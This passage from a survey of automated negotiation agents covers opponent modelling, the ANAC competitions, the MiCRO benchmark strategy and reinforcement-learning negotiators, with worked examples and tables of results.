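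Suppose the employer's agent knows that the candidate wants more money and more remote days, but not which matters more. It starts with a probability of 50% for each ranking and sets σ at 0.25. The table shows how the same three offers change its estimate.

| Candidate's offer | Expected utility | Utility if salary matters most | Utility if remote days matter most | Probability that salary matters most |
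|---|---|---|---|---|
| High salary, 4 remote days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| High salary, 2 remote days | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 63% |
| High salary, 0 remote days | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 94% |

The first offer gives no information about the weights, because it is the candidate's favourite deal under either ranking. The candidate then concedes faster than the model predicts, but the mismatch is smaller if salary matters most to the candidate.

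The same model can misjudge a candidate that never concedes. Suppose the employer's agent knows that the candidate cares most about a high salary, but not whether it prefers four remote days or none. The candidate wants four, and in every round it asks for a high salary with four remote days. That offer is always worth 1 to the candidate, but the model is built on the assumption that the candidate concedes, so that its offers lose 0.05 in utility to it each round. If the candidate preferred no remote days, the same offer would be worth 0.67 to it. By the eighth identical offer, this false hypothesis fits the record of offers better than the true one, because a lower utility is closer to what the model predicts after several concessions.

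The number of hypotheses also grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten issues with five possible scoring rules each give about 35 trillion combinations of issue rankings and rules. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore designed a scalable version that learns each weight and each scoring rule separately, using its current best estimates for everything else. With five possibilities for each weight and five for each rule, it updates only 100 hypotheses.

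The full model was tested in a negotiation over a service contract with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. A dealer using the model got a utility of 0.83, and the buyer got 0.76. A dealer that conceded by looking only at its own utility got 0.64, and the buyer got 0.56, so learning was better for both sides. A dealer using the Trade-off strategy, which looks for deals similar to the buyer's last offer, came close to the model's results, with 0.78 for itself and 0.77 for the buyer. In a domain with ten issues and more than seven million deals, the scalable version of the model and the Trade-off strategy performed similarly. The buyer in the service-contract test always used the Trade-off strategy, so the results don't show how the model performs against opponents that break its assumptions.

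Researchers are still revising the assumption about how opponents concede. *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, by Chang and Fujita, replaces it with a more general one so that the model can handle a wider range of opponent strategies.

### Predicting the opponent's concessions

An agent may also try to predict how much better the opponent's offers will get if it waits. Williams and colleagues built an agent, IAMhaggler2011, that does this with Gaussian process regression. It divides the negotiation into short periods and records the best offer it receives in each, measured by its own utility. Using only the best offers removes much of the noise when an opponent alternates between good and bad offers.

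The method assumes that offers made close together in time have similar utilities, and that this correlation weakens as the gap grows. Suppose the agent initially expects offers worth 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the best offer in the first period is worth 0.7. For a time soon afterwards, with a correlation of 0.8, it predicts 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.66, and the standard deviation falls to 0.2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.12. For a much later time, with a correlation of 0.3, the prediction is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.19. After more periods, the agent combines all the recorded offers in a similar way and accounts for the correlations between them.

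The agent uses the predictions to decide how fast to concede. Suppose it expects an offer worth 0.7 when 60% of the time has passed and one worth 0.8 at 90%. If the discount factor d is 0.5, discounting reduces these to 0.46 and 0.43, so the agent should aim for the earlier deal. This approach does not require the opponent to follow a particular formula. IAMhaggler2011 came third in ANAC 2011. It did much better than the other agents in large domains but was only average in small ones.

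An agent can also try to forecast how the negotiation will end. *Predicting the Outcome of Ongoing Automated Negotiations* presents PrONeg, a method that does this from the incoming offers alone, without an opponent model or earlier training.

### Measuring a model's accuracy

Experimenters know both agents' utility functions, so they can compare a model's estimates with the true utilities. They can measure the average error over all deals, count the pairs of deals that the model ranks in the wrong order, or calculate the correlation between estimated and true utilities. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the true utilities.

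The job example shows why a good accuracy score may not be enough. Suppose the employer's agent learns nothing and guesses, as before, that the candidate shares its weights but wants the opposite. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.72 with the candidate's true utilities and rank 27 of the 36 pairs of deals correctly. But the agent undervalues the good trade, so when it wants a deal worth between 0.65 and 0.7 to itself, it proposes a low salary with two remote days, which the candidate will refuse. After three offers, the frequency model's estimates have a correlation of 0.80, only slightly higher, but an agent using them picks the good trade.

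Researchers therefore also measure how an opponent model affects the final deal, including the deal's utility, how long it took to reach and how far it is from Pareto-efficient. These results also depend on the rest of the agent, so researchers change only the opponent model to make the comparison fair.

### Swapping models between agents

In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues tested six opponent models, most of them from ANAC agents. They put each model into four time-dependent agents with values of the concession parameter e from 0.1 to 2. The agents used the model only to choose among deals worth about the same to themselves. For comparison, they tested the agents with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences.

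The agents faced eight opponents. Four were time-dependent, including one that never conceded, and a fifth offered every possible deal in order from its best to its worst. The other three were the competition agents Gahboninho, HardHeaded and IAMcrazyHaggler. The seven scenarios ranged from a laptop sale with 27 possible deals to a travel domain with 188,160. One version of the experiment gave the agents three minutes of real time, while the other limited the number of rounds instead, so a slow model was not penalized. The two versions together included 17,920 negotiations.

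| Opponent model | Average utility with a clock | Average utility with a fixed number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.7191 |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.7192 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Agent Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
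| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Most of the models helped, and the best frequency models did almost as well as perfect knowledge. But in negotiations run against a clock, perfect knowledge added only 0.016, or about 2%, to these agents' results.

Speed explains some of the differences. Agent Smith's model was the best of the six when computing time did not matter. When computing time counted, the model was so slow that agents using it got through only about 4,700 rounds per negotiation on average, compared with 7,400 for agents without a model, and most of its advantage disappeared. The scalable Bayesian model was also slow, and it did worse than no model when computing time counted.

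The Bayesian models' assumptions caused problems as well, and the best frequency models beat them even without a clock. Against IAMcrazyHaggler, which picks its offers at random, the frequency models raised the agents' average utility by about 0.03 to 0.04, while both Bayesian models lowered it slightly. IAMcrazyHaggler's offers showed no steady concession for the Bayesian models to detect. A frequency model correctly treated all the deals IAMcrazyHaggler had offered as about equally attractive to it.

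The gains varied widely across opponents and domains. More than four-fifths of the benefit from HardHeaded's model came from negotiations with two of the eight opponents, Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler. Perfect knowledge added 0.041 in the travel domain but almost nothing in the smallest domains. Models also helped more in scenarios where most possible deals were far from efficient, but seven scenarios are too few to reliably separate this effect from that of domain size.

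### Why better knowledge may add so little

Even without a model, these agents reached agreements that were on average only 0.006 from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, so there was very little left to gain. Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences cut the distance to 0.0007. An agent that makes thousands of offers is likely to find a good trade even if it picks at random from the deals it is willing to propose. A model should be more useful when there are few offers, as in negotiations between people, who may exchange only about ten.

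An agent may also have little to gain from modelling an opponent that already models it well. Agents negotiating against HardHeaded, which had a good preference model of its own, gained almost nothing from modelling it. If one side keeps proposing efficient deals, the other can benefit by accepting one.

This kind of agent uses its preference model only to choose among deals that its bidding strategy has already selected. Halfway through the negotiation, the Conceder candidate offers a middle salary with no remote days, and even perfect knowledge of the employer's preferences would not change that offer. A Boulware candidate would still be asking for nearly everything at that point. The bidding strategy determines how the two sides share the gains, and the preference model mainly helps them avoid wasting any.

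This explanation also fits the BOA experiments, where the choice of opponent model mattered little. The best combined acceptance rule beat the next-offer rule by about five times the gain from perfect knowledge here, but this comparison is rough because the acceptance rules were tested with different opponents and scenarios.

However, the model-swapping experiment tested only one use of an opponent model. An agent can also use its estimates to look for the Nash point, to measure how much the opponent has really conceded, or to decide how quickly to concede. In these cases the model affects how much the agent asks for, so its accuracy could matter more.

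### Learning from one negotiation to the next

If two agents meet repeatedly, each can use what it learned about the other's strategy in earlier negotiations. ChargingBoul did this in ANAC 2022, where agents faced the same opponent many times in a row. It combines a frequency model of preferences with two simple measures of the opponent's behaviour (Shymanski, 2025, *ChargingBoul*).

At the end of each negotiation, ChargingBoul splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half and counts the distinct offers in each. If the later half has more, the agent adds 1 to an index, discards the earlier half and repeats the test on what remains. An index of 5 means the opponent's offers were still becoming more varied within the last sixteenth of the list. ChargingBoul calculates a second index in the same way, using the average utility it would get from the offers.

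If the first index is at least 5, ChargingBoul classifies the opponent as Boulware. Otherwise, it calls the opponent a Hardliner if the second index is 2 or less, and a Conceder if it is higher. It then adjusts its own time-dependent strategy for the next negotiation. By default, e is 0.1 and the target never falls below 0.5. Against a Conceder, the agent lowers this minimum to 0.4 to make a deal more likely. Against a Boulware opponent, it uses this formula:

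e = 0.2 × 2^(5 − first index)

An index of 5 gives an e of 0.2, and an index of 7 gives 0.05, so the later the opponent conceded last time, the later ChargingBoul concedes now.

If there is still no deal near the end, ChargingBoul concedes further to Boulware opponents by lowering its minimum to 0.3. For an opponent with an index of 5, this happens in the last 3% of the time. ChargingBoul then proposes the best offer it has received, if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and the frequency model estimates that it is worth less than 0.6 to the opponent. The 0.6 limit stops a stubborn opponent from getting a very favourable deal this way. Hardliners get no late concession, because Shymanski reasoned that repeated impasses would hurt them more than ChargingBoul over a whole tournament.

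ChargingBoul came second for individual utility in 2022, with an average of 0.724, just 0.001 behind the winner. One entrant had a bug that prevented most of its deals, and when the organisers ran an unofficial repeat after its designers fixed the bug, ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when the agents competed without their learning mechanisms, which suggests that its basic strategy was already strong against this group. The designers of another agent, ANOTO, later tested ChargingBoul against a different selection of leading agents, and it came tenth, with 0.62.

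## What have the competitions since 2010 shown?

Researchers could swap parts between so many agents because the agents all ran on one platform, Genius. Before Genius, researchers usually claimed improvements on a few example domains, as Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*. Genius provided common scenarios and opponents, and made it possible to hold ANAC, which has ranked new agents every year since 2010.

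### Genius and its successors

Genius runs negotiations between two agents, or between an agent and a person who makes offers on screen. It enforces the protocol, keeps time and logs the offers. A designer essentially writes two methods, one that receives the opponent's offer and one that returns the agent's reply (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012, *GENIUS*). The agent can look up the issues, the time and its own utility for any deal, but not the opponent's utility.

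The researcher can see both utility functions. Genius plots every possible deal by its value to the two sides, marks the Pareto-efficient deals and the Nash point, and shows how far each offer is from the efficient ones. It also classifies the agents' moves. A move is "unfortunate" if the agent means to concede but makes an offer worse for the opponent than its own previous one. The linear candidate in the job example does this just before the halfway point, when it moves from a high salary with no remote days to a middle salary with four remote days. The candidate gives up 0.05 in utility, but the deal's value to the employer drops from 0.7 to 0.15.

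Lin and colleagues tested the platform on 65 students. In one experiment, 51 undergraduates wrote agents for a job negotiation with 1,296 possible deals. They then received the analysis tools and had several days to revise their agents. Average utility rose from 517 to 525 for the employer and from 490 to 505 for the candidate, on scales with maximums of 620 and 635. All the students received the tools, so part of this small gain may have come from having a second try. In a tobacco-control negotiation that the students had not seen, the revised agents reached a full agreement only 32% of the time, compared with 64% in the job negotiation.

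In the other experiment, 14 graduate students began with the job domain and later received the tobacco domain as a second example. Half of them also got logs of their agents' negotiations, which helped some find bugs or notice that their agents were too stubborn. In a third domain that none of the students had seen, the original agents reached agreement in 66.5% of negotiations and the revised agents in 76.8%. Even agents whose designers knew the tobacco domain reached agreement there only about half the time, so the undergraduates' lack of experience with it probably explains only part of their agents' drop.

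The competition has changed platforms twice. According to the NegMAS documentation page *ANAC Competition*, the main league ran on Genius until 2019 and on GeniusWeb from 2020 to 2023. Since 2024 it has run on NegMAS, for which designers write agents in Python. NegMAS can run many older agents, so researchers can still test new agents against past winners.

### How a tournament works

Teams submit their agents without knowing the scenarios. In the usual format, every agent meets every other agent in every scenario and plays both sides, with three minutes for each negotiation. An agent's main score is its average utility. The organisers have often given a second prize for results that are good for all parties, measured by social welfare or the product of their utilities. After the competition, they publish the agents' code.

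The organisers change the rules regularly, partly in response to discussions with the teams. The table shows the years in which the main league added a major new challenge.

| Year | New challenge | Agents | Winner (individual utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First competition, with two parties and additive utility functions | 7 | Agent K |
| 2011 | Deals can lose value over time | 18 | HardHeaded |
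| 2012 | Reservation values | 17 | CUHKAgent |
| 2013 | Learning from earlier negotiations | 19 | The Fawkes |
| 2014 | Very large domains with non-linear utility functions | 21 | AgentM |
| 2015 | Three parties | 24 | Atlas3 |
| 2019 | Agents know only part of their own side's preferences | 18 | AgentGG |
| 2020 | Agents can ask for more information about those preferences | 13 | No published ranking |
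| 2024 | Agents know the opponent's utility function, but not its reservation value | 19 | Shochan |
| 2025 | Several deals in sequence | 17 | RUFL and SAC Agent (tied) |

Each change affected what a good agent had to do. After reservation values were introduced, for instance, even an agent with a good model of its opponent's preferences could not be sure when the opponent would prefer to walk away. In 2010, each agent had its own three minutes, but since 2011 the two sides have shared them, so a slow agent also uses up its opponent's time.

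The 2015 competition returned to additive utility functions but put three agents in each negotiation. The agents took turns, and a deal needed all three to agree. A full tournament would have taken too long, because 24 agents can form 2,024 groups of three. The organisers split the agents into four pools of six, which reduced the number of groups to 80, but the qualifying round still took two weeks on five computers.

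Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)* that Atlas3 won the final both for individual utility and for the product of the three negotiators' utilities. Its individual utility was 0.481, and the next five agents scored between 0.443 and 0.471. RandomDance came third for individual utility but sixth for the product, so an agent's rank could depend on the measure.

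ANAC has also added separate leagues since 2017, including ones for supply chains, the board game Diplomacy and negotiation with people. According to its rules, the main league, now called the ANL, challenged agents in 2026 to mislead the opponent's model while still getting a good deal. ANAC (2026) plans to add a league in 2027 in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

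### No strategy wins everywhere

After six competitions, Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* that no strategy beats all the others in every scenario. An agent's performance depends on the opponent, the size of the domain and how much the parties' interests conflict, among other things.

In the first competition, a different agent did best in each of the three scenarios. Nozomi did best in a sale of bicycle parts, which had 180 possible deals and strong opposition. Yushu did best in the tobacco negotiation, which had 576 deals and medium opposition, and Agent K did best in negotiating a joint holiday, which had 188,160 deals and weak opposition. Agent K won the competition because it also came second in the other two scenarios.

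Most of the agents had trouble with the holiday scenario because it had too many deals to list and compare. Only Agent K, Nozomi and the two agents from the University of Southampton could negotiate effectively with one another there, so they had fewer impasses and higher scores. An agent that checks every possible deal may therefore do well in small domains and fail in a large one.

It is harder to tell from these results how conflict affects the rankings, because the largest domain also had the weakest opposition. The 2015 scenarios separated size from conflict better. They came in five pairs, ranging from 5 to 65,536 possible deals. The two scenarios in each pair were the same size, but one was more competitive. In four of the pairs, they also had the same discount and reservation value. However, the published final rankings averaged scores over all ten scenarios, so they do not show which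 agents did better when conflict was stronger.

An overall ranking also depends on which scenarios the organisers choose. With more small domains and fewer large ones, Agent K might not have won in 2010. The ranking depends on which agents take part too, as in Faratin and colleagues' experiment.

Jonker and colleagues concluded from the competitions that tough agents did better, opponent models mattered less than researchers had expected, and simple models worked best. The experiments that swapped opponent models between agents support the last two conclusions, but they used the same kind of scenario as the early competitions.

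### The 2025 competition

The 2025 competition, the 16th, had 42 teams. In the main league, one agent negotiated with several others in sequence, and its score depended on the combination of deals it made. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) describe two of the scenarios in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

In one competition scenario, a job hunter bargains with several employers over salary and office days, and only the best deal counts. Suppose the job hunter already has a deal worth 0.7. A second offer worth 0.65 adds nothing, while one worth 0.85 adds 0.15. The first deal therefore acts as a reservation value in later negotiations. The job hunter can also be tougher with the first employer if there are others still to come.

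In the other scenario, a buyer wants, say, ten units in total from several sellers, and its utility falls if it ends up with more or fewer. The value of each purchase depends on what the buyer can get later. Aydoğan and colleagues found that agents handled the uncertainty about later deals in three ways. A pessimistic buyer assumes it will make no more deals, so it tries to get all ten units from the first seller. An optimistic buyer might plan to get five from each of two sellers and assume the second deal will go as planned. A contingent buyer estimates the probabilities of different later deals and chooses the quantity that is best on average.

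Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. If each negotiation has 100 possible deals and can also end without one, four negotiations have about 104 million combined outcomes. Several agents had memory problems, and their designers tried remedies such as considering only a sample of the outcomes.

Two of the top three agents were pessimistic, which gives little support to the organisers' view that ignoring future deals limited the pessimistic agents' performance. One of them, SAC Agent, learned how fast to concede and tied for first place with RUFL at 0.399. RUFL estimated the value of future deals with a limited search. The two agents differed in many other ways, so the tie does not show that looking ahead is useless. The extra computation may have cancelled out much of the benefit, or other parts of the agents may have mattered more.

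In the supply chain league, each agent tries to make the most profit by running a factory that buys materials and sells products. The agent bargains over price and quantity with several partners at once and pays a penalty if it fails to meet its commitments.

The difficulty is coordinating the deals. Suppose a factory needs ten units and has three suppliers. If it asks each for ten and they all agree, it has 20 too many, but if it splits the order into three, three and four and one supplier refuses, it has too few.

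The league has two tracks. In OneShot, each agent either buys or sells, and goods perish at the end of each day. In Standard, each agent does both, can store goods for a fee, and negotiates delivery dates, so today's deals affect what it needs later.

Agents with simple rules designed for this market won both tracks, as they had in 2024. The Standard winner, AS0, set its minimum prices from expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that every contract would contribute to a profit. Three agents shared the OneShot title, including CostAverseAgent, which put avoiding losses ahead of seeking high profits. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that in a volatile market with many simultaneous negotiations, robust behaviour and cost control often work better than complex opponent models. That is plausible, but the only evidence is that such agents won. Nobody tested the explanation by changing one component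 at a time, as researchers did in the BOA experiments.

Progress also slowed. From 2020, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner. In 2025, the 2024 OneShot winner still had the highest score, 1.0915, while the three new winners scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896. In Standard, only AS0 beat the 2024 winner, by 1.009 to 0.992. The rules had not changed, and teams could study and reuse the earlier agents' code. The nearly equal OneShot scores may mean that the agents are close to the best possible result, or only that they have become similar. A ranking can't show which is true, because it compares agents only with each other.

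### MiCRO, a strategy with no opponent model

One way to judge a benchmark is to see how well a very simple agent does on it. De Jonge (2022) designed one in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy*. MiCRO stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. It works like this:

1. Before the negotiation, it sorts all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
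2. At each turn, it counts how many different offers it has made and how many it has received.
3. If it has not made more than it has received, the next deal on its list becomes its next offer. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
4. It accepts the opponent's offer if that is at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

It never offers or accepts a deal below its reservation value.

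If both sides in the job example use MiCRO, each works down its own list until they reach the good trade, a high salary with no remote days. The candidate proposes this deal as its third offer, and the employer accepts because the deal is also next on its own list.

MiCRO does not give in to a stubborn opponent. If the employer only ever offers a middle salary with no remote days, a MiCRO candidate makes two different offers and then repeats them until the deadline. Without a deal, both sides get their reservation value of 0.3. A candidate that kept conceding would have accepted the employer's offer and got 0.35. MiCRO's refusal leaves the candidate 0.05 worse off and the employer 0.55 worse off, so an employer that knows how MiCRO works has a good reason to concede.

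Like tit for tat, MiCRO answers concessions with concessions, but it counts the opponent's new offers and ignores how much each one concedes. A new offer counts even if it is worse for MiCRO than the last one, because the opponent may still have given something up. MiCRO does not estimate the opponent's preferences or predict its behaviour. It needs only its own ranking of the deals, not a utility function.

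De Jonge tested MiCRO against leading agents from four competitions, using domains from ANAC 2012 and 2013. The table shows average utilities, first including and then excluding negotiations in which an agent faced a copy of itself.

| Opponents from | Domains | MiCRO, with copies | Best rival, with copies | MiCRO, without copies | Best rival, without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
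| 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

De Jonge's conclusion that MiCRO "clearly outperforms" all these agents is too strong. MiCRO tied with the best 2019 agent, and with the best 2012 agent when negotiations between copies of the same agent were not counted. Some of its other leads were small. The 2018 and 2019 agents were also designed for different conditions from those in the tests, namely negotiations with three parties and with partly known preferences. The 2012 and 2013 tests were fairer, and MiCRO still at least matched agents that used much more complicated methods.

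De Jonge also examined which agent would do best against each opponent. In all four tests, the best reply to MiCRO was MiCRO. Two MiCRO agents therefore form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side could gain by switching to another tested agent. In the 2018 test, two copies of the agent Beta One were also in equilibrium, but they got only 0.708 each, compared with 0.745 for two MiCRO agents.

### Were the domains too easy?

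De Jonge attributes MiCRO's success to a kind of symmetry in most of these domains. In the job example, the good trade is third on both parties' lists, so two MiCRO agents reach it together. This trade is also the Nash point.

If the lists were less symmetrical, conceding at the same rate would be less fair. Suppose the candidate prefers 20 deals to the Nash point, while the employer prefers only three. With its fourth offer, the employer proposes the Nash point, but the candidate is still asking for its fourth-favourite deal. If both keep conceding one deal at a time, they may well meet at a deal that favours the candidate.

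To measure this, De Jonge calculated how far each side must go down its list before the two sides have a deal in common, and proved that MiCRO never agrees to less than this level if its opponent is consistent (for instance, if it does not reject a deal and then propose one that is worse for itself). In 29 of the 35 domains from ANAC 2012 and 2013, the level was within 0.1 of the Nash point's utility for both sides, and in 20 it was within 0.05. An agent could therefore get close to the Nash point in most of these domains without learning anything about its opponent.

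The earlier finding that even a perfect opponent model adds little came from experiments on similar domains, so a model could still be valuable in less symmetrical ones. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to automated negotiation and objects only to conclusions based solely on these domains.

MiCRO also depends on being able to make many offers. In the largest domain, with 390,625 possible deals, two MiCRO agents always reached agreement within 80 seconds, but people could not exchange nearly as many offers. De Jonge intended MiCRO as a benchmark, not as an agent for practical use.

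MiCRO's record in ANAC was mixed. It came ninth of 19 agents in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*. It may have placed lower in 2022 because it concedes in reply to every new offer, even if the opponent would have kept conceding anyway. In a large field, other agents can gain more from such opponents. A later analysis of the 2022 entrants found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium, so it would be a strong choice if everybody picked their agent carefully. Tournament rankings, however, depend on how an agent does against the agents people actually submitted, including the weak ones.

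The organisers had seen some of the problem. Jonker and colleagues wrote that improvements in two-party negotiations with additive utilities had become small within a few years, and the community then looked for new challenges. The 2014 competition used non-linear utilities, and the next one added a third party. These changes are a reasonable defence of the competition, but the old domains stayed in use. De Jonge notes that studies from 2021 still tested new agents on them, and that the 2018 and 2019 competitions used domains of the same linear type.

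Adding a third party does not seem to have made the scenarios much harder for MiCRO. The extended version makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. If it instead matched the opponent with the most new offers, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding in response to each other while a third agent conceded nothing.

This rule could leave all three agents stuck. An agent that likes the current offer accepts it instead of proposing a new one, so if the third agent refuses, nobody's count goes up. The researchers solved this by counting each newly accepted offer as though the accepting agent had proposed it.

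The extended MiCRO negotiated in ten scenarios from ANAC 2015 against the winners of three competitions with three-party negotiations. It averaged 0.814, followed by AgreeableAgent2018 with 0.805, PonPoko with 0.796 and Atlas3 with 0.758. The lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. Three MiCRO agents again formed an equilibrium, with 0.837 each, but MiCRO was not the best choice in every group. As the third negotiator alongside one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko agent, it averaged 0.631, the lowest of the four agents in that position, while AgreeableAgent2018 averaged 0.701.

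These results support the criticism that many standard ANAC scenarios were too easy to show the value of a sophisticated strategy, but they don't show whether the same is true of the competition's harder settings. De Jonge recommends the non-linear domains of 2014 and the game of Diplomacy as better tests. MiCRO was also not designed for the kind of problem in the 2025 main league, where an agent cannot simply rank its deals in advance because the value of each one depends on deals it has yet to make.

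## Do agents that learn their strategy beat agents designed by hand?

Most of the agents described so far follow rules that a designer wrote and tuned by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program does the trial and error. The agent negotiates thousands of times, receives a numerical reward, and increasingly favours the moves that led to higher rewards.

Learning a negotiation strategy is difficult because there are so many possible deals. An agent that had to learn the value of offering each deal separately would need an enormous number of negotiations, and it could not use what it learned about salaries to book a holiday. Li, Mu and Qi (2024), in *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation*, give the example of two traders who can swap any combination of their items. With 20 items between them, they have more than a million possible trades, while most earlier learning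 agents chose among no more than a few hundred actions or set a few continuous quantities. The agent also has to negotiate with unfamiliar opponents, and a move that works against a Conceder may fail against a Boulware agent.

The usual solution is for the agent to learn what utility to ask for. Another component then finds a deal worth about that much, as in the BOA design. A target of 0.7 means the same thing in every domain, so the agent can use what it learned from negotiating salaries when it negotiates a holiday booking.

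### RLBOA

Bakker, Hammond and colleagues (2019) trained a bidding strategy this way in *RLBOA*. Their agent divides the utility scale into ten equal bins. At each turn, it considers which bins its own last two offers and the opponent's last two offers fall into, all measured by its own utility function, and which fifth of the negotiation it is in. That makes about 50,000 possible situations, however many deals the domain has.

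The agent can open in any bin. After that, it can raise its demand by one bin, lower it by one bin or keep it the same. A frequency model picks the deal in the chosen bin that seems best for the opponent, and the agent uses the next-offer rule to decide when to accept.

The agent learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how well the negotiation will turn out if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, it updates the estimate:

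Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · the highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward, γ is the weight on future rewards, and α, set to 0.15, controls how fast the estimates change. The reward is 0 until the negotiation ends. Then it is the utility of the deal, or the reservation value if there is no deal.

Suppose the candidate has been asking for a high salary with two remote days, worth 0.85, and moves down a bin to a high salary with no remote days. The employer accepts, so the reward is 0.7. If the table's estimate for this move was 0.5, it rises to 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.53. In later negotiations, this higher estimate can raise the estimates for the moves that lead to this one. During training, the agent makes a random move one time in ten to keep trying alternatives.

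Bakker and colleagues tested their learning agent against a Boulware agent, a linear agent and two tit-for-tat agents, all of them simple. The six scenarios had between 256 and 46,656 possible deals, with weak or strong opposition. In the first experiment, the agent trained against a single opponent in all six scenarios, and in the second, against all four opponents in a single scenario. The researchers counted a result as good if it was at least two standard deviations above the average of an agent that made random offers. The learning agent's results were good in 41 of 48 tests in the first experiment and 39 of 48 in the second. After training on about 40,000 negotiations with the Boulware agent, the learning agent averaged 0.88 against that opponent, 0.41 more than the random agent.

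The agent had mostly learned to ask for a lot and wait. This works well against time-dependent opponents, but tit-for-tat opponents concede only after the other side does. In the second experiment, the agent scored 0 in four tests, all against tit-for-tat opponents in scenarios with strong opposition.

Bakker and colleagues wanted to show that their method could learn at all, and it did. But they tested it on the same opponents and scenarios used in training, and a random bidder is a weak rival, so the results don't show whether learned strategies beat good hand-designed ones.

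### Learned strategies against competition agents

Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, tested an agent called ANESIA against stronger opponents. A neural network sets the lowest utility the agent will accept and adjusts it during the negotiation, without using bins. ANESIA also learns a schedule of tactics from a list its designers supplied. In one learned schedule, it bids like a Boulware agent for the first 40% of the time, then proposes deals it estimates to be Pareto-efficient. In the last 10%, it makes small changes to the opponent's latest offer.

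The researchers first trained the network on negotiations by AgentGG, the winner of ANAC 2019. They then searched for the schedule that did best against AgentGG, KakeSoba and SAGA in three domains. They tested ANESIA against the same three agents in the same domains, and then against eight other ANAC agents in eight new domains. The table shows the full results of the first test and the results for four of the nine agents in the second.

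| Test | Agent | Average over all negotiations | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar opponents | ANESIA | 0.39 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Familiar opponents | KakeSoba | 0.71 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Familiar opponents | AgentGG | 0.65 | 75% | 0.87 |
| Familiar opponents | SAGA | 0.58 | 87% | 0.67 |
| New opponents | ANESIA | 0.66 | 51% | 0.95 |
| New opponents | PonpokoAgent | 0.76 | 74% | 0.89 |
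| New opponents | FSEGA2019 | 0.74 | 83% | 0.82 |
| New opponents | AgentGP | 0.66 | 58% | 0.88 |

Bagga and colleagues conclude that ANESIA outperforms its rivals in individual utility, but this is true only in the last column, which leaves out failed negotiations. Like the fixed threshold of 0.9 in the acceptance experiments, ANESIA makes excellent deals but too few of them. Over all negotiations, it came last of four against the agents it had trained with and tied for sixth of nine against the new ones.

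The rules explain some of this. ANESIA had to estimate its own user's preferences from a ranking of a small share of the deals, while six of the eight new opponents came from the 2017 and 2018 competitions and were given their exact utility functions. However, FSEGA2019 and AgentGP had the same handicap as ANESIA, which lost to one and tied with the other.

Training on AgentGG's negotiations seems to have made ANESIA pickier but no more successful. A version without this training reached a deal 80% of the time. Its deals were worth only 0.74 on average, but its average across all negotiations was 0.67, about the same as the full version's.

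Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021), in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, got better results from an agent that can change strategy mid-negotiation. They trained separate bidding strategies against a few basic opponents, using Soft Actor-Critic, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, which makes an agent harder to predict. A neural network uses the other side's last 20 offers to estimate which of the training opponents it most resembles, and the agent switches to the matching strategy.

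The agent started with a strategy trained against random offers, and the researchers then added one for a Boulware opponent and one for a tit-for-tat opponent. They added a new strategy only if it scored at least 10% more than the existing agent against the opponent it had trained with. They also tried strategies trained against leading ANAC agents, but none of these met the threshold.

The agent trained in only one domain, a camera sale with 3,600 possible deals. The researchers tested it there and in 17 other domains from ANAC 2013. It averaged 25% more than the best of seven leading agents from 2015 to 2017 had averaged in negotiations within that group. In a larger test with 47 agents, it averaged 11% more than the best of them, and 30 of the 47 differences were statistically significant.

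This is much better evidence for learning, because nearly all the opponents and domains were new to the agent. But deals kept their full value until the deadline, and some of the opponents, such as Atlas3 and PonpokoAgent, came from competitions with three-party negotiations. The agent also used the hand-designed combined acceptance rule, so its bidding may not fully explain its results. MiCRO's later success in domains from the same year shows that an agent can do well there without learning anything.

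### Tuning a hand-built agent

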